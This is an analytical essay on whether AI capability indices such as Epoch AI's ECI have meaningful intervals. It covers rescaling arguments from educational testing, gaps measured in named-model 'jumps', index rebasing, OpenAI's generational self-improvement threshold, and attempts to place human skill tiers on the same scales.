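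Suppose three workers are busy 40%, 60% and 90% of the time. Moving the 60% worker from a machine that runs 90% of the time to one that runs 60% of the time cancels that worker's advantage over a 40% worker who stays on the 90% machine, since both pairs produce 36% of the maximum. The same change of machine cancels the 90% worker's advantage over the 60% worker, with both pairs producing 54%. The theorist therefore reports two equal steps between the workers, while the engineer reports steps of 20 and 30 percentage points. The theorist's score is the logarithm of the engineer's, so this is another case of Lord's rescaling. Both scales are sound and measure something real, and the firm has to decide which one it cares about.

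Test scores have the same problem. On a Rasch scale, raising a student's chance of answering correctly from 10% to 90% takes the same gain in ability on a very easy question as on a very hard one. Ballou showed colleagues and graduate students two sets of seven mathematics items. One set required little more than finger counting, and the other included fractions, percentages, algebra and solid geometry. He asked who would have to learn more mathematics, a student going from two correct answers to seven on the easy set or one doing the same on the hard set. Of 108 people, 47 chose the hard set, 13 chose the easy set and 33 said that there was no determinate answer. Only 15 said that the amounts were equal, as the Rasch scale implies. The survey was not scientific, as Ballou concedes, and some respondents were thinking of study time.

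In a 1981 sample for one American test, average reading scores rose by 91 points from grade 1 to grade 2 and by 5 points from grade 11 to grade 12. Older pupils may learn that much less, or the scale may compress advanced learning into a few points. We can't tell which from the answers to the test questions.

Epoch AI's claim is true by construction within the model if "impressive" means an equal change in log odds on the same benchmark. If the word means an equal amount of research effort, usefulness or intelligence, we need evidence from outside the model.

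### Benchmarks break the Rasch conditions

The Rasch defence doesn't apply to the ECI, because the slopes of its benchmarks are unequal. WeirdML is harder than ARC-AGI at 150 points, but easier at 140, where the formula predicts 39% on WeirdML and 24% on ARC-AGI. This reversal violates single cancellation, which requires the benchmarks to have the same order of difficulty at every capability level.

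Unequal slopes don't by themselves rule out equal intervals. Ballou points to an extension of the theory that includes slopes as a third factor, and he criticises Rasch's followers for claiming that only the one-slope model can have equal intervals. The extension compares test-takers on questions that share a slope, then joins the results. But it has its own conditions, and someone would have to show that benchmark data meet them.

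Averaging scores across questions makes this harder. The two-question Rasch benchmark described earlier (difficulties −2 and 2) has an expected score of 39% at a capability of −1 and 61% at a capability of 1. A benchmark with a single Rasch question of difficulty 0 has expected scores of 27% and 73%. The two-question benchmark is therefore easier at −1 and harder at 1, even though every question follows the Rasch model, and its expected score doesn't follow a logistic curve. Results on individual questions would remove this problem but not Lord's.

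### A straight line fits about as well

Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the S-shaped curve by fitting a different one. In their "clipped linear" model, a benchmark score is flat at first, rises in a straight line with capability, and is flat again once it reaches 100%. They used cross-validation, which means fitting a model to most of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

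| Curve | R² | Mean squared error | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped (logistic) | 0.864 | 0.0098 | −6,490 |
| Clipped linear | 0.868 | 0.0095 | −6,472 |

The straight line does very slightly better on R² and squared error, but the S-curve does better on AIC, a standard measure of fit for which lower is better. The results probably differ because AIC describes the fit to the data used for estimation. By the usual formula, an AIC of −6,490 corresponds to a squared error of about 0.005, half the error in the table. The difference between the curves is tiny compared with typical prediction errors, which are about 10 percentage points.

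The choice between the S-curve and the straight line affects the spacing of scores. On a single benchmark, a climb from 90% to 99% is 1.7 times as large as a climb from 50% to 80% under the S-curve, but less than a third as large under the straight line. The same data are therefore compatible with quite different intervals, at least when only one benchmark can place a model on the scale.

I wouldn't conclude from this that the ECI's spacing is mostly an artefact of the curve. Where many benchmarks overlap, a model usually has some scores in the middle range, where the S-curve is close to a straight line. The two fits might therefore space the models similarly, but we can't tell whether they do by comparing how well they fit.

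This result is separate from Lord's argument, which concerns the choice between C and e^C, a choice no data could settle. Better data could decide between the clipped line and the S-curve, because they predict different scores near 0% and 100%. Both curves also rely on the strong assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from shifting and stretching. If each benchmark could have any rising curve, the data would determine only the order of the models.

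### Between ordinal and interval

A scale can lie between interval, where equal steps are equal amounts, and ordinal, where scores give only a ranking. In *Between the ordinal and the interval*, a 2013 talk on educational testing, Andrew Ho (not the Ho of the ECI paper) says that educational score scales are not interval scales. He observes that analysts either use methods that need only order, hope that their results are robust, or repeat the analysis on alternative scales. Repeating the analysis makes sense only if the scale lies between ordinal and interval, so that some rescalings are plausible and others are too extreme to take seriously. Andrew Ho proposes debating where a given scale lies on this continuum and then measuring how "scale-dependent" each result is.

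Even a modest rescaling can change how pupils' gains compare. Ballou rescaled the mathematics scores of 98,760 pupils in a southern American state so that the median pupil gained about the same amount in every grade. The relationship between the old and new scales departed only modestly from a straight line. On the old scale, a pupil who stayed at the 90th percentile from grade 2 to grade 3 gained 0.95 times as much as one who stayed at the 10th percentile. On the new scale, the ratio was 7.9. The effect was smaller by grade 8, when the ratio was 1.13 on the old scale and 2.35 on the new one.

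The forum essay that traces the ECI's spacing to modelling assumptions is more pessimistic. It accepts that the choice of curve changes only fine detail, but reports that ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks. Ranks are a poor measure of progress, because a developer that split one big improvement into a hundred small releases would add a hundred ranks instead of one, with no extra gain in capability.

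A deeper problem, according to the essay, is that people design new benchmarks to separate the current leading models, so the scale changes along with the capability it measures. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, much like the pattern that led Lord to rescale. On this view, even a perfect Rasch version of the ECI would have equal intervals only in the log odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and general capability could be any increasing function of those log odds.

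That seems right to me as a criticism of the word "linear", but some statements about gaps are still useful. Even according to the essay, we can often roughly rank gaps that we can't measure. We may have no unit of democracy, but we can still say that the United States is much further from North Korea than from Iceland.

### The rescaling test

A useful test of a statement about an index is whether it stays true under every reasonable rescaling. An order-preserving change of scale doesn't change which of two models has the higher number. It also keeps any gap larger than the gaps inside it, so the distance from GPT-4o to GPT-5 always exceeds the distance from GPT-4o to o1, which lies between them. Predicted benchmark scores stay the same too, because the difficulties and curves change together with the capabilities.

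Comparisons of adjacent gaps are less secure. In Ho and colleagues' units, the gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is four times the gap from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In predicted WinoGrande percentages it is 2.7 times as large, and in odds it is 7 times as large. The later gap is larger on all three scales, but it is four times as large only in Ho and colleagues' units.

Ballou warns that researchers tend to call a rescaling reasonable when it leaves their results intact, so it is better to decide in advance which rescalings count as reasonable. One way is to set a range for how much more a unit of capability near GPT-5 counts than a unit near GPT-4. Exponentiating the paper's scale makes the unit near GPT-5 count 2.9 times as much. Lord's formula, which he derived from real test data, produces a similar stretch between abilities of −1.5 and 1.5. I would therefore expect a statement to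 hold under at least a threefold stretch in either direction. This is a judgement, and someone with good outside evidence could defend a wider or narrower range.

We can also calculate how unequal the scale's units would have to be to reverse a comparison, considering only exponential rescalings. The claim that GPT-4o to o1 was a bigger step than o1 to GPT-5 reverses once a unit near GPT-5 represents about 2.2 times as much capability as one near GPT-4. The claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is closer to GPT-4 than to GPT-5 reverses only if a unit near GPT-4 represents about 27 times as much capability as one near GPT-5. These figures treat the capability estimates as exact, so statistical error adds further uncertainty. Rates of progress need the same check because they compare gaps over time.

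The two jumps in Epoch AI's example are not equal on the odds scale. Forty ECI points are about 1.7 of the paper's units, so the jump from 140 to 150 is more than five times as large as the jump from 100 to 110.

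## Can well-known models serve as the measuring stick?

Ho and colleagues suggest expressing gaps between models as fractions or multiples of the "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump", which readers may already have a feeling for because many AI researchers have used both models. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so one jump is 1.05 units. OpenAI's o1-mini, run at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.16, which is 0.56 units above GPT-4, or about half a jump.

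A model's lead can be measured in jumps, where one jump is the gap between two well-known models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. This unit is based on models rather than benchmarks because more people know the models. The number of jumps is a ratio of two gaps, so it doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit. On the ECI, GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4 and Gemini 4 Argon is 16 points above GPT-5, so Argon's lead over GPT-5 is two-thirds of a jump.

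Ho and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. Intuitions about models are often vague, and even someone who knows GPT-4 and GPT-5 well has no experience from which to judge what tasks a system two jumps better than today's best could do. Ho and colleagues also doubt that people can judge differences in capability reliably. Speed and price affect what users think of a model, and the index includes neither.

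The choice of jump also matters, because the same forecast sounds like much more progress when it is counted in smaller jumps. Ho and colleagues project a gain of 1.65 units over three years, which they describe as three jumps from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 or two jumps from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The same gain is about 1.6 jumps from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

### GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5

Ho and colleagues also fitted their model to a longer period that includes models from before 2023. In that version GPT-3 scores 1.01, GPT-4 scores 1.62 and GPT-5 scores 2.61. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 0.99 units, about 1.6 times the 0.61-unit jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people were less impressed by GPT-5 than they had been by GPT-4.

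The paper offers two explanations. One is that OpenAI and its competitors released many notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, such as GPT-4o and o3, but fewer between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so users saw the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in smaller steps. The other is that the estimates for early models are unreliable because those models have few benchmark scores.

The "GPT-3" in this comparison is text-davinci-001, a later version that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The original GPT-3 of 2020 would probably have scored lower, which would make the first jump larger. The two jumps would be equal if it scored 0.63, which is 0.38 units below text-davinci-001.

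An error in GPT-4's score would lengthen one jump and shorten the other, because GPT-4 is the end of the first and the start of the second. If its true score were 1.81 instead of 1.62, both jumps would be 0.80 units. That difference of 0.19 units is about 4.5 ECI points, slightly more than the roughly 4 points between Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4 and the upper end of its 90% interval. The second jump is therefore probably larger on this scale, but not by a secure margin.

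The comparison also depends on the spacing of the scale. Taking the natural logarithm of each score is an order-preserving rescaling, and it makes the jumps equal:

| Model | Raw score | Jump from previous model | Logarithm of score | Jump from previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.01 | | 0.01 | |
| GPT-4 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 2.61 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

The logarithm gives equal jumps only because GPT-4's score is 1.6 times GPT-3's and GPT-5's is 1.6 times GPT-4's, and those ratios depend on the arbitrary choice of WinoGrande as the zero. But it takes little stretching to make the jumps equal. With the exponential rescalings from the last section, they become equal once a unit near GPT-4 counts about 1.8 times as much as a unit near GPT-5. That is well within the threefold range suggested there, so we can't use the index to show that the users were wrong.

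Users who went from GPT-3 to GPT-4 got a new kind of product as well as better answers, so their judgments may also reflect the change in product. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the series, describes GPT-3 as a text predictor, GPT-4 as a chat assistant that also accepts images, and GPT-5.x as a "routed" assistant, which directs requests to different models behind one name. The survey adds that tools and routing make the newer models harder to compare directly.

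The size of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 also depends on what people use the models for, so two users can disagree about it and both be right about their own work. GPT-4 already solved 92% of the school word problems in GSM8K, so GPT-5 could add at most 8 percentage points for a user with similar questions. On the competition problems in OTIS Mock AIME, the score rose from 1% to about 90%.

### One name, several scores

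A scale needs fixed anchor points, but a single model name often covers several versions and settings. The table gives examples from the early edition of Epoch AI's ECI.

| Name | Lower score | Higher score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 122.2 (June 2023) | 125.7 (March 2023) | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 (June 2024) | 133.6 (October 2024) | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 138.1 (no extended reasoning) | 142.5 (extended reasoning) | 4.4 |
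| GPT-5 | 149.6 (high effort) | 150.0 (medium effort) | 0.4 |

The later version of GPT-4 has the lower score, but this may be noise. The two versions are within 2 percentage points of each other on both benchmarks in that table, and both scores lie within Epoch AI's later interval for the March version. The difference in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 row is harder to dismiss as noise, because the model's score on OTIS Mock AIME rises from 36% to 78% with extended reasoning.

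These differences change the length of the stick. The GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump is 23.9 points from the March version of GPT-4 to GPT-5 at high effort, but 27.8 points from the June version to medium effort. o1-mini (high) is 0.46 of a jump above GPT-4 if the jump is March-to-medium and 0.53 if it is June-to-medium. "About half" is accurate enough for both, but a claim of 0.46 or 0.53 would need to name the exact versions. Models with GPT-5 in their names also differ, with GPT-5 nano about 11 points below GPT-5.

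Epoch AI avoids part of this problem by using one particular version of each model as an anchor, but the choice of version still affects the rest of the scale. Suppose it had given the value 130 to the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June version. The gap between that version and GPT-5 would grow from 16.4 points to 20, so each old point would become 1.22 new ones. GPT-4 would drop from 125.7 to 120.4 without any change in its test results.

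Epoch AI warns that its calibration points "may be revisited" as it adds models and benchmarks. Picking two other models or values would only shift and stretch the scale. But new data can move models relative to each other, as happened to Kimi K2, and then no single formula converts scores from one edition to the next.

Developers also withdraw old models, and outsiders then can't run them on new benchmarks. A withdrawn model's score depends on its existing results and on comparisons with other models tested on the same benchmarks. Even a model that remains available may be too weak for new tests to measure. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1% on FrontierMath and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, so harder benchmarks would reveal almost nothing about its distance from GPT-5. The position of Epoch AI's lower anchor therefore depends on older benchmarks, and on models that did reasonably well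 on both old and new ones. Fewer and fewer readers will remember what GPT-4 was like to use, so it will also mean less to them as a reference point.

### When an index is rebased

GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 53 on version 4.3 because Artificial Analysis had changed the index. A chart combining the two scores would show an 8-point fall in capability, even though the model had not become worse.

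This kind of change is called rebasing. A weighted average saturates much as a single benchmark does, so publishers replace easy tests with harder ones, and the scores of existing models drop. But the ECI assigns a harder benchmark a higher difficulty, so a model that does badly on it need not lose points.

Rebasing an average is also messier than converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, because models can lose different amounts and change rank. Suppose an index averages two tests. Model X scores 90 and 50, for an average of 70, and model Y scores 80 and 50, for an average of 65. The publisher then replaces the first test with a harder one, on which X scores 40 and Y scores 50. X's average falls to 45 and Y's to 50, so Y now ranks above X.

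When statisticians change the basket of goods in a price index, the standard method is to calculate the index for one period with both baskets and join the two series there. An AI index could do the same by scoring a group of models on both versions. This would make the series continuous, but the conversion between versions would still depend on which models were in the group, since X and Y would give different results. It is simpler to compare models only within one version, so a score of 61 or 53 should always come with a version number.

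### Months of progress as a unit

We can also use known models to convert a gap into time. A claim that a company made "eight months of progress in two" means that its gain over two months would have taken eight months at an earlier rate. We calculate this by dividing the gain by the earlier rate, so the answer depends on which rate we choose.

Adding older models lowers Ho and colleagues' main estimate from 0.55 units a year to 0.42. Their data also fit two straight lines that meet in April 2024, with a rate of 0.352 before that date and 0.689 after it. The table shows how long a gain of 8 ECI points (about 0.34 of the paper's units) takes at each rate.

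| Reference rate | Units a year | Time that 8 points would take |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 0.352 | 11 months |
| Longer period, with older models | 0.42 | 10 months |
| Main estimate | 0.55 | 7 months |
| After April 2024 | 0.689 | 6 months |

If a company gained these 8 points in two months, it was progressing three to six times as fast as before. The most recent rate is probably the fairest comparison for judging whether something has just changed. An older rate can make the change look more dramatic, which gives some writers a reason to use it.

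The same ambiguity appears in the paper. Ho and colleagues checked whether models do better on benchmarks that developers like to report than on other benchmarks. They found a difference of 0.12 units, which was not statistically significant, and called it a sixth of a year's progress. That fraction matches the rate of progress after April 2024. At their main rate of 0.55 units a year, the same difference would be more than a fifth of a year's progress.

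Some statements about time don't need a rate. GPT-5 nano at medium effort scored 139.2 in the early edition of the ECI. The best model of September 2024, o1-mini (high), scored 136.8, and o1 reached about 140.7 that December. GPT-5 nano came out in August 2025, so it was between eight and eleven months behind the frontier. This estimate uses only release dates and the order of the scores, so it holds under any order-preserving rescaling, although errors in the scores could still change it. The method doesn't work for a model that is ahead of all others, the case in which people most want to talk about months of progress, because there is no earlier date to compare it with.

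### Years of learning

Education researchers have used a similar unit for much longer. They usually measure the effect of a teaching programme in standard deviations of pupils' test scores, a unit that means little to most parents and politicians. So they divide the effect by the amount pupils normally gain in a year and report "years of learning".

The weakness is again that the result depends on the reference rate. In the 1981 reading scores mentioned earlier, a programme that added 10 points would equal about six weeks of learning at the rate between grades 1 and 2, but two years at the rate between grades 11 and 12.

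In *Translating Standardized Effects of Education Programs Into More Interpretable Metrics* (2019), Matthew Baird and John Pane listed the properties that a good translation should have and compared four options: years of learning, comparison with the effects of other programmes, percentile gains, and the probability that a pupil scores above a proficiency threshold. They concluded that years of learning performed worst and percentile gains performed best.

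Their preferred option, percentiles, is hard to apply to AI models. "From the 50th to the 58th percentile" makes sense for pupils because their population is large and fairly stable. There is no such population of models, and a developer could change every percentile by releasing ten small variants. Their criticism of years of learning also applies to AI, perhaps with more force, since the yearly gain in AI depends so much on the period.

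### OpenAI's generational threshold

So far, vague units have led to misleading sentences or charts, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a generation jump in a safety rule. The framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including AI self-improvement, the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research.

Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, gives two ways to reach the Critical threshold in this category. One, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The other, a lagging indicator, is a "generational model improvement (e.g., from OpenAI o1 to OpenAI o3)" in a fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), at a pace sustainable "for several months". If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls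 that would meet a Critical standard.

This rule combines the problems of named models and calendar units. It's also not clear how large its example jump, from o1 to o3, is. In the early edition of the ECI, o1 (high) has 140.7 points and o3 (high) has 144.3, a gap of 3.6 points, which is the same as the gap between the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the paper's main fit, the step from o1 to o3 is 0.23 units, or about 5.5 points, while the two Claude versions are only 0.16 units apart. Either way, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is between five and seven times as large as this "generation".

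The time is just as uncertain. The benchmark table dates o1 to 17 December 2024 and o3 to 16 April 2025. That is a gap of about 17 weeks, a fifth of which is 3.4 weeks. Starting from o1-preview, in September 2024, makes the gap 31 weeks and a fifth of it 6.2 weeks. OpenAI's figure of four weeks implies a normal time of 20 weeks. The reference year is also uncertain, because 2024 includes the break in the rate that Ho and colleagues found in April. Five times the rate before the break is 1.8 units a year, and five times the rate after it is 3.4.

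*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, makes a similar objection. It points out that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement in practical terms, gives no way to decide whether two releases are equivalent steps, and doesn't say how long "several months" is. The post also calls the fivefold speed-up too permissive, since Anthropic set its own threshold at twofold. It proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, reaches two months.

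The first two of these gaps are serious. To decide whether some later improvement is "equivalent" to the step from o1 to o3, OpenAI has to compare differences in capability at different places on a scale, and benchmark results alone don't determine how those differences compare. The answer could depend on the choice of scale, which OpenAI has not announced and would be making under commercial pressure after seeing the results. The third gap matters because it affects how late confirmation comes. If "several months" means three, fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace would have gone by before anyone could confirm that the lagging indicator had been met. The leading indicator is supposed to give earlier warning, but "superhuman research scientist" also needs a test.

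If progress has become three or four times faster, the choice of scale and reference period could decide whether development stops. The choice matters less for a fivefold acceleration, which would be so large that people inside the company would notice it on any reasonable scale. A defender could also say that the example was never meant as a precise unit, and that a rule with an exact index value would be easier to game or might become obsolete when the index changed.

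OpenAI's cybersecurity rules offer an alternative, a threshold defined by what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, puts Astra at the Critical cybersecurity threshold because the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This is also hard to judge, but evaluators can at least test it on one model without measuring how far that model is from an earlier one.

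The wording of the self-improvement threshold may change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 update. On 30 November, OpenAI published an essay with a different idea for common standards. According to *ChatGPT Turns 4* (The Free Press Journal, 2026), the company now sees perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for capability thresholds, and plans to publish its own progress on this measure.

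Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next word or word fragment as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. The number has a definite meaning only for a given text and a given way of dividing it into fragments, so developers would have to agree on both. They could still dispute whether equal differences in perplexity represent equal improvements, because researchers also use the logarithm of perplexity, which spaces the same models differently. That choice would affect a threshold based on the speed of generational improvements, which depends on the size of the steps between models, but not a threshold at a fixed perplexity, which depends only on whether a model is above or below it.

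## Can the scale be marked with human skill levels?

Epoch AI describes an ECI value, on its own, as an abstract number. Comparing it with named models helps only people who have used those models, whereas almost everyone has some idea of what a graduate or a specialist can do. The OECD, which publishes its own scales of AI capability, says that comparing AI with human skills helps policymakers judge what role AI could play in education, work and everyday life.

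### People as extra test-takers

The simplest method is to enter groups of people into the calculation as if they were models. Many benchmark papers report how people did on the same questions, and we can read a response curve backwards to turn a score into a capability:

capability = difficulty + (logit of the score) / slope

Crowd workers, for instance, scored 77% on ARC-AGI, which is a logit of 1.21. With the ARC-AGI difficulty and slope given earlier, this score alone would put them at 145.4 + 1.21/0.21, or about 151 ECI points, just above GPT-5. When a group has several scores, its fitted capability is the value that comes closest to matching all of them.

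In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab applied this method to Ho and colleagues' data. Its paper, *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, sorts the human scores in the literature into tiers.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Capability | Scores behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | MMLU 35%, ScienceQA 88% |
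| Skilled Generalist | people with advanced education in another field | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 22%, GSM8K 97%, MATH Level 5 40%, OSWorld 72% |
| Domain Expert | PhD-level specialists in the subject | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81% and 70%, MMLU 90% |
| Committee of Domain Experts | pooled results of specialists | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 80% |
| Top Performer | the best individual results | 4.53 | MATH Level 5 90%, GeoBench 90% |

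(MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, GPQA Diamond graduate-level science questions, OSWorld computer tasks and PRBench Finance professional finance tasks.)

The Lab set its zero point using ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, while Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande, so the two scales' capability scores are not quite in the same units. GPT-5 scores 2.81 on the Lab's scale and 2.65 on Ho and colleagues'. On the Lab's scale, Skilled Generalists are just below Claude 3 Opus, and Domain Experts are level with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

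The Lab then drew a straight line through the best three models at each date. By this estimate, AI passed the Average Human in December 2022, the Skilled Generalist in February 2024 and the Domain Expert in May 2025, and will pass the Top Performer in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The interval leaves out any error in the Top Performer's position of 4.53, which is based on two people: a mathematician with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the best player of GeoBench, a geography game. The dates imply a gain of about 0.8 units a year, so an error of half a unit in that position would move the crossing by seven months, outside the interval in either direction.

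A reader of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's post objected that AI can't have passed the average human, since the average human is still employable. The Lab answered that specialists took these tests under time limits and did worse than the leading models, and that its claim covers only closed-ended technical questions like these. That is a fair answer, but with a claim that narrow, "Domain Expert" is a misleading label for a point on the scale. "Score of specialists on graduate-level multiple-choice questions" would be more accurate.

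### When people and models find different things hard

The tiers come out in a sensible order only because the Lab first removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. These tests are easy for people but were hard for AI models, in several cases by design. With all 38 benchmarks in the fit, the Average Human ranked above both the Skilled Generalist and the Domain Expert.

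The ARC-AGI figure shows how this happens. The Lab's later list of human scores includes high-school students in OTIS, an American olympiad training programme, who averaged 53% on OTIS Mock AIME. By the rough slopes worked out earlier, that score corresponds to about 139 ECI points. The crowd workers' 77% on ARC-AGI corresponds to about 151. If both figures were right, then by the formula the crowd workers would score more than 90% on OTIS Mock AIME, where the olympiad students solve about half the problems.

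Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. It occurs when people of equal ability from two populations have unequal chances of answering a question correctly. For example, an arithmetic problem about cricket scores is probably easier for Indian pupils than for American pupils who are equally good at arithmetic. Testing organisations look for such questions and usually delete them, which works when there are few. The differences between people and AI models affect whole categories of task, so deleting the questions changes what the test is about. The Lab says that its main results apply only to technical and scientific benchmarks.

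Missing data exaggerate the problem, because crowd workers have mostly taken the easy tests and specialists the hard ones. The Lab therefore reran the full set of benchmarks with invented scores, giving graduates and specialists 100% wherever average people had scored above 90%. Most expert groups moved back above the Average Human, although the Lab still thought that tier was implausibly high. It expects that more data would probably resolve the anomaly.

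More data would put the human tiers in the right order, but it wouldn't settle where they belong among the models. Someone who solves nearly all of ARC-AGI and guesses on GPQA has no single place on a scale where many models do the reverse. The mismatch also shrinks as models improve. At 166 points, the level of the leading models in October 2026, the ARC-AGI curve predicts a score of 99%. A tier that depends on ARC-AGI therefore means something different in a fit with old models than in a fit with new ones.

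### Who took the tests

Most tiers have only two to four scores, and some of these are strange. The Skilled Generalist's 40% on MATH Level 5 comes from one computer science student who, according to the Lab's notes, does not especially like mathematics. The committee's 80% on PRBench Finance is the rate at which experts agreed with one another. The 35% on FrontierMath is the share of problems that at least one team solved in four and a half hours with internet access, and the teams had 40 people in total. Three volunteers answered every question on VPCT, a set of visual physics puzzles.

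The Lab's later table lists these three volunteers at 99.9%, the value Epoch AI also substitutes for a perfect score. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% is 14 ECI points higher than 98%, so a rounding choice would move the volunteers' position by more than the gap between many models.

Human scores also depend on how participants are selected and paid. Specialists scored 81% on GPQA Diamond in the benchmark's own paper, while a different group that OpenAI recruited scored 70%. This gap of 0.63 logits would correspond to 3 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 8 points on one as shallow as WeirdML.

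The tiers are also a matter of judgement. Between its two studies, the Lab moved the olympiad medallist's 90% from Top Performer to Domain Expert. It also moved a 90% on MMLU, which the benchmark's paper gives as an estimate rather than a measured score, from Domain Expert to a new tier for the best high-school students.

### Four axes instead of one

At the end of August 2026 the Lab published a model with four skills, after conceding that a single axis for humans and AIs is hard to defend. Each test-taker has four abilities, a₁ to a₄, and each benchmark has four weights, w₁ to w₄, that fix how much each ability counts:

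score = g + (1 − g) × σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − difficulty)

Here g is the score that guessing alone would earn. In the four-skill model, ARC-AGI can have a large weight on one ability and GPQA on another, so a person may beat an AI model on the first benchmark and lose to it on the second without contradiction. The four-skill model is also much better at predicting scores that the Lab held back.

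The difficulty is that only 6% of the possible scores exist, so the method has to estimate the average test-taker's four abilities from about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the same calculation found different sets of axes. The Lab therefore required a Domain Expert to be at least as good as a Skilled Generalist on every skill, and a committee to be at least as good as its members. It also favoured solutions in which each new model in a family was better than the last. With these assumptions, every run found the same four axes, which the Lab named after the benchmarks that define them.

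| Axis | Defining benchmarks | Best models, August 2026 | Projected crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | about Skilled Generalist | Domain Expert by spring 2027, Top Performer by mid-2028 |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | WMDP, GPQA, FrontierMath | above every human tier | already passed |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | about Skilled Generalist | Committee of Domain Experts by mid-2027 |
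| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and similar | unknown, since nobody ran the newest models on these tests | none |

On the scientific axis, scoring above a human tier may be weak evidence that a model can do research. Specialists scored 43% on WMDP Chemistry, a test of hazardous knowledge, while the best model scored 81%. Every model on this axis since 2023 is above the human baselines, including models that nobody would have trusted with a research project. The Lab's explanation is that these benchmarks reward broad recall across a field, which few humans have.

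The positions on the other axes are much less certain than the table suggests. Four of the ten runs place the human tiers on average 2.7 units lower on Agentic Capabilities and 0.7 units higher on Fluid Intelligence. In those runs, the best models are about to pass every human tier in agentic work but still trail the Average Human on abstract puzzles. Both sets of positions fit the scores equally well, so the data are not enough to tell whether the best AI models of August 2026 were worse than a crowd worker at such puzzles or as good as a science graduate.

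The Lab's list of human scores has no specialist scores on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, so the Domain Expert's place on the Fluid Intelligence axis rests on the assumption that specialists are at least as good as generalists, plus indirect evidence from mixed benchmarks. The assumption is doubtful for this skill, since an elderly chemistry professor may well solve fewer abstract puzzles than a graduate student. The list also has no human scores for the three benchmarks that define Agentic Capabilities. Dates for passing experts on these two axes are therefore mostly forecasts of when AI will reach an assumed expert level.

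### Levels defined by how many people succeed

Researchers can also build the scale from people, rather than adding people to a scale built from models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 rubrics, each covering one thing a question can require, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each question gets a level from 0 to 5 or above on every rubric. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question of level l, which means one in 10 at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. For the knowledge rubrics, levels 1 to 5 roughly follow the stages of schooling from elementary to graduate education.

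The language model GPT-4o assigned demand levels to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions on which no other demand has a higher level. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and an average accuracy of 62% on the questions used for that estimate. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the accuracy to below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3. It would also stay the same if other models were added to the study or removed from it, whereas adding new models can change old models' scores on the ECI.

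Zhou and colleagues ran two tests of whether the levels are meaningful. In the first, five people applied the rubrics to a sample of questions and reached a consensus, which agreed well with GPT-4o's ratings (an average rank correlation of 0.86). In the second, more demanding test, a simple classifier used only the levels to predict which questions a given model would get right. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing), averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model, which takes much more computation, matched the simple classifier on familiar questions but did worse on new ones.

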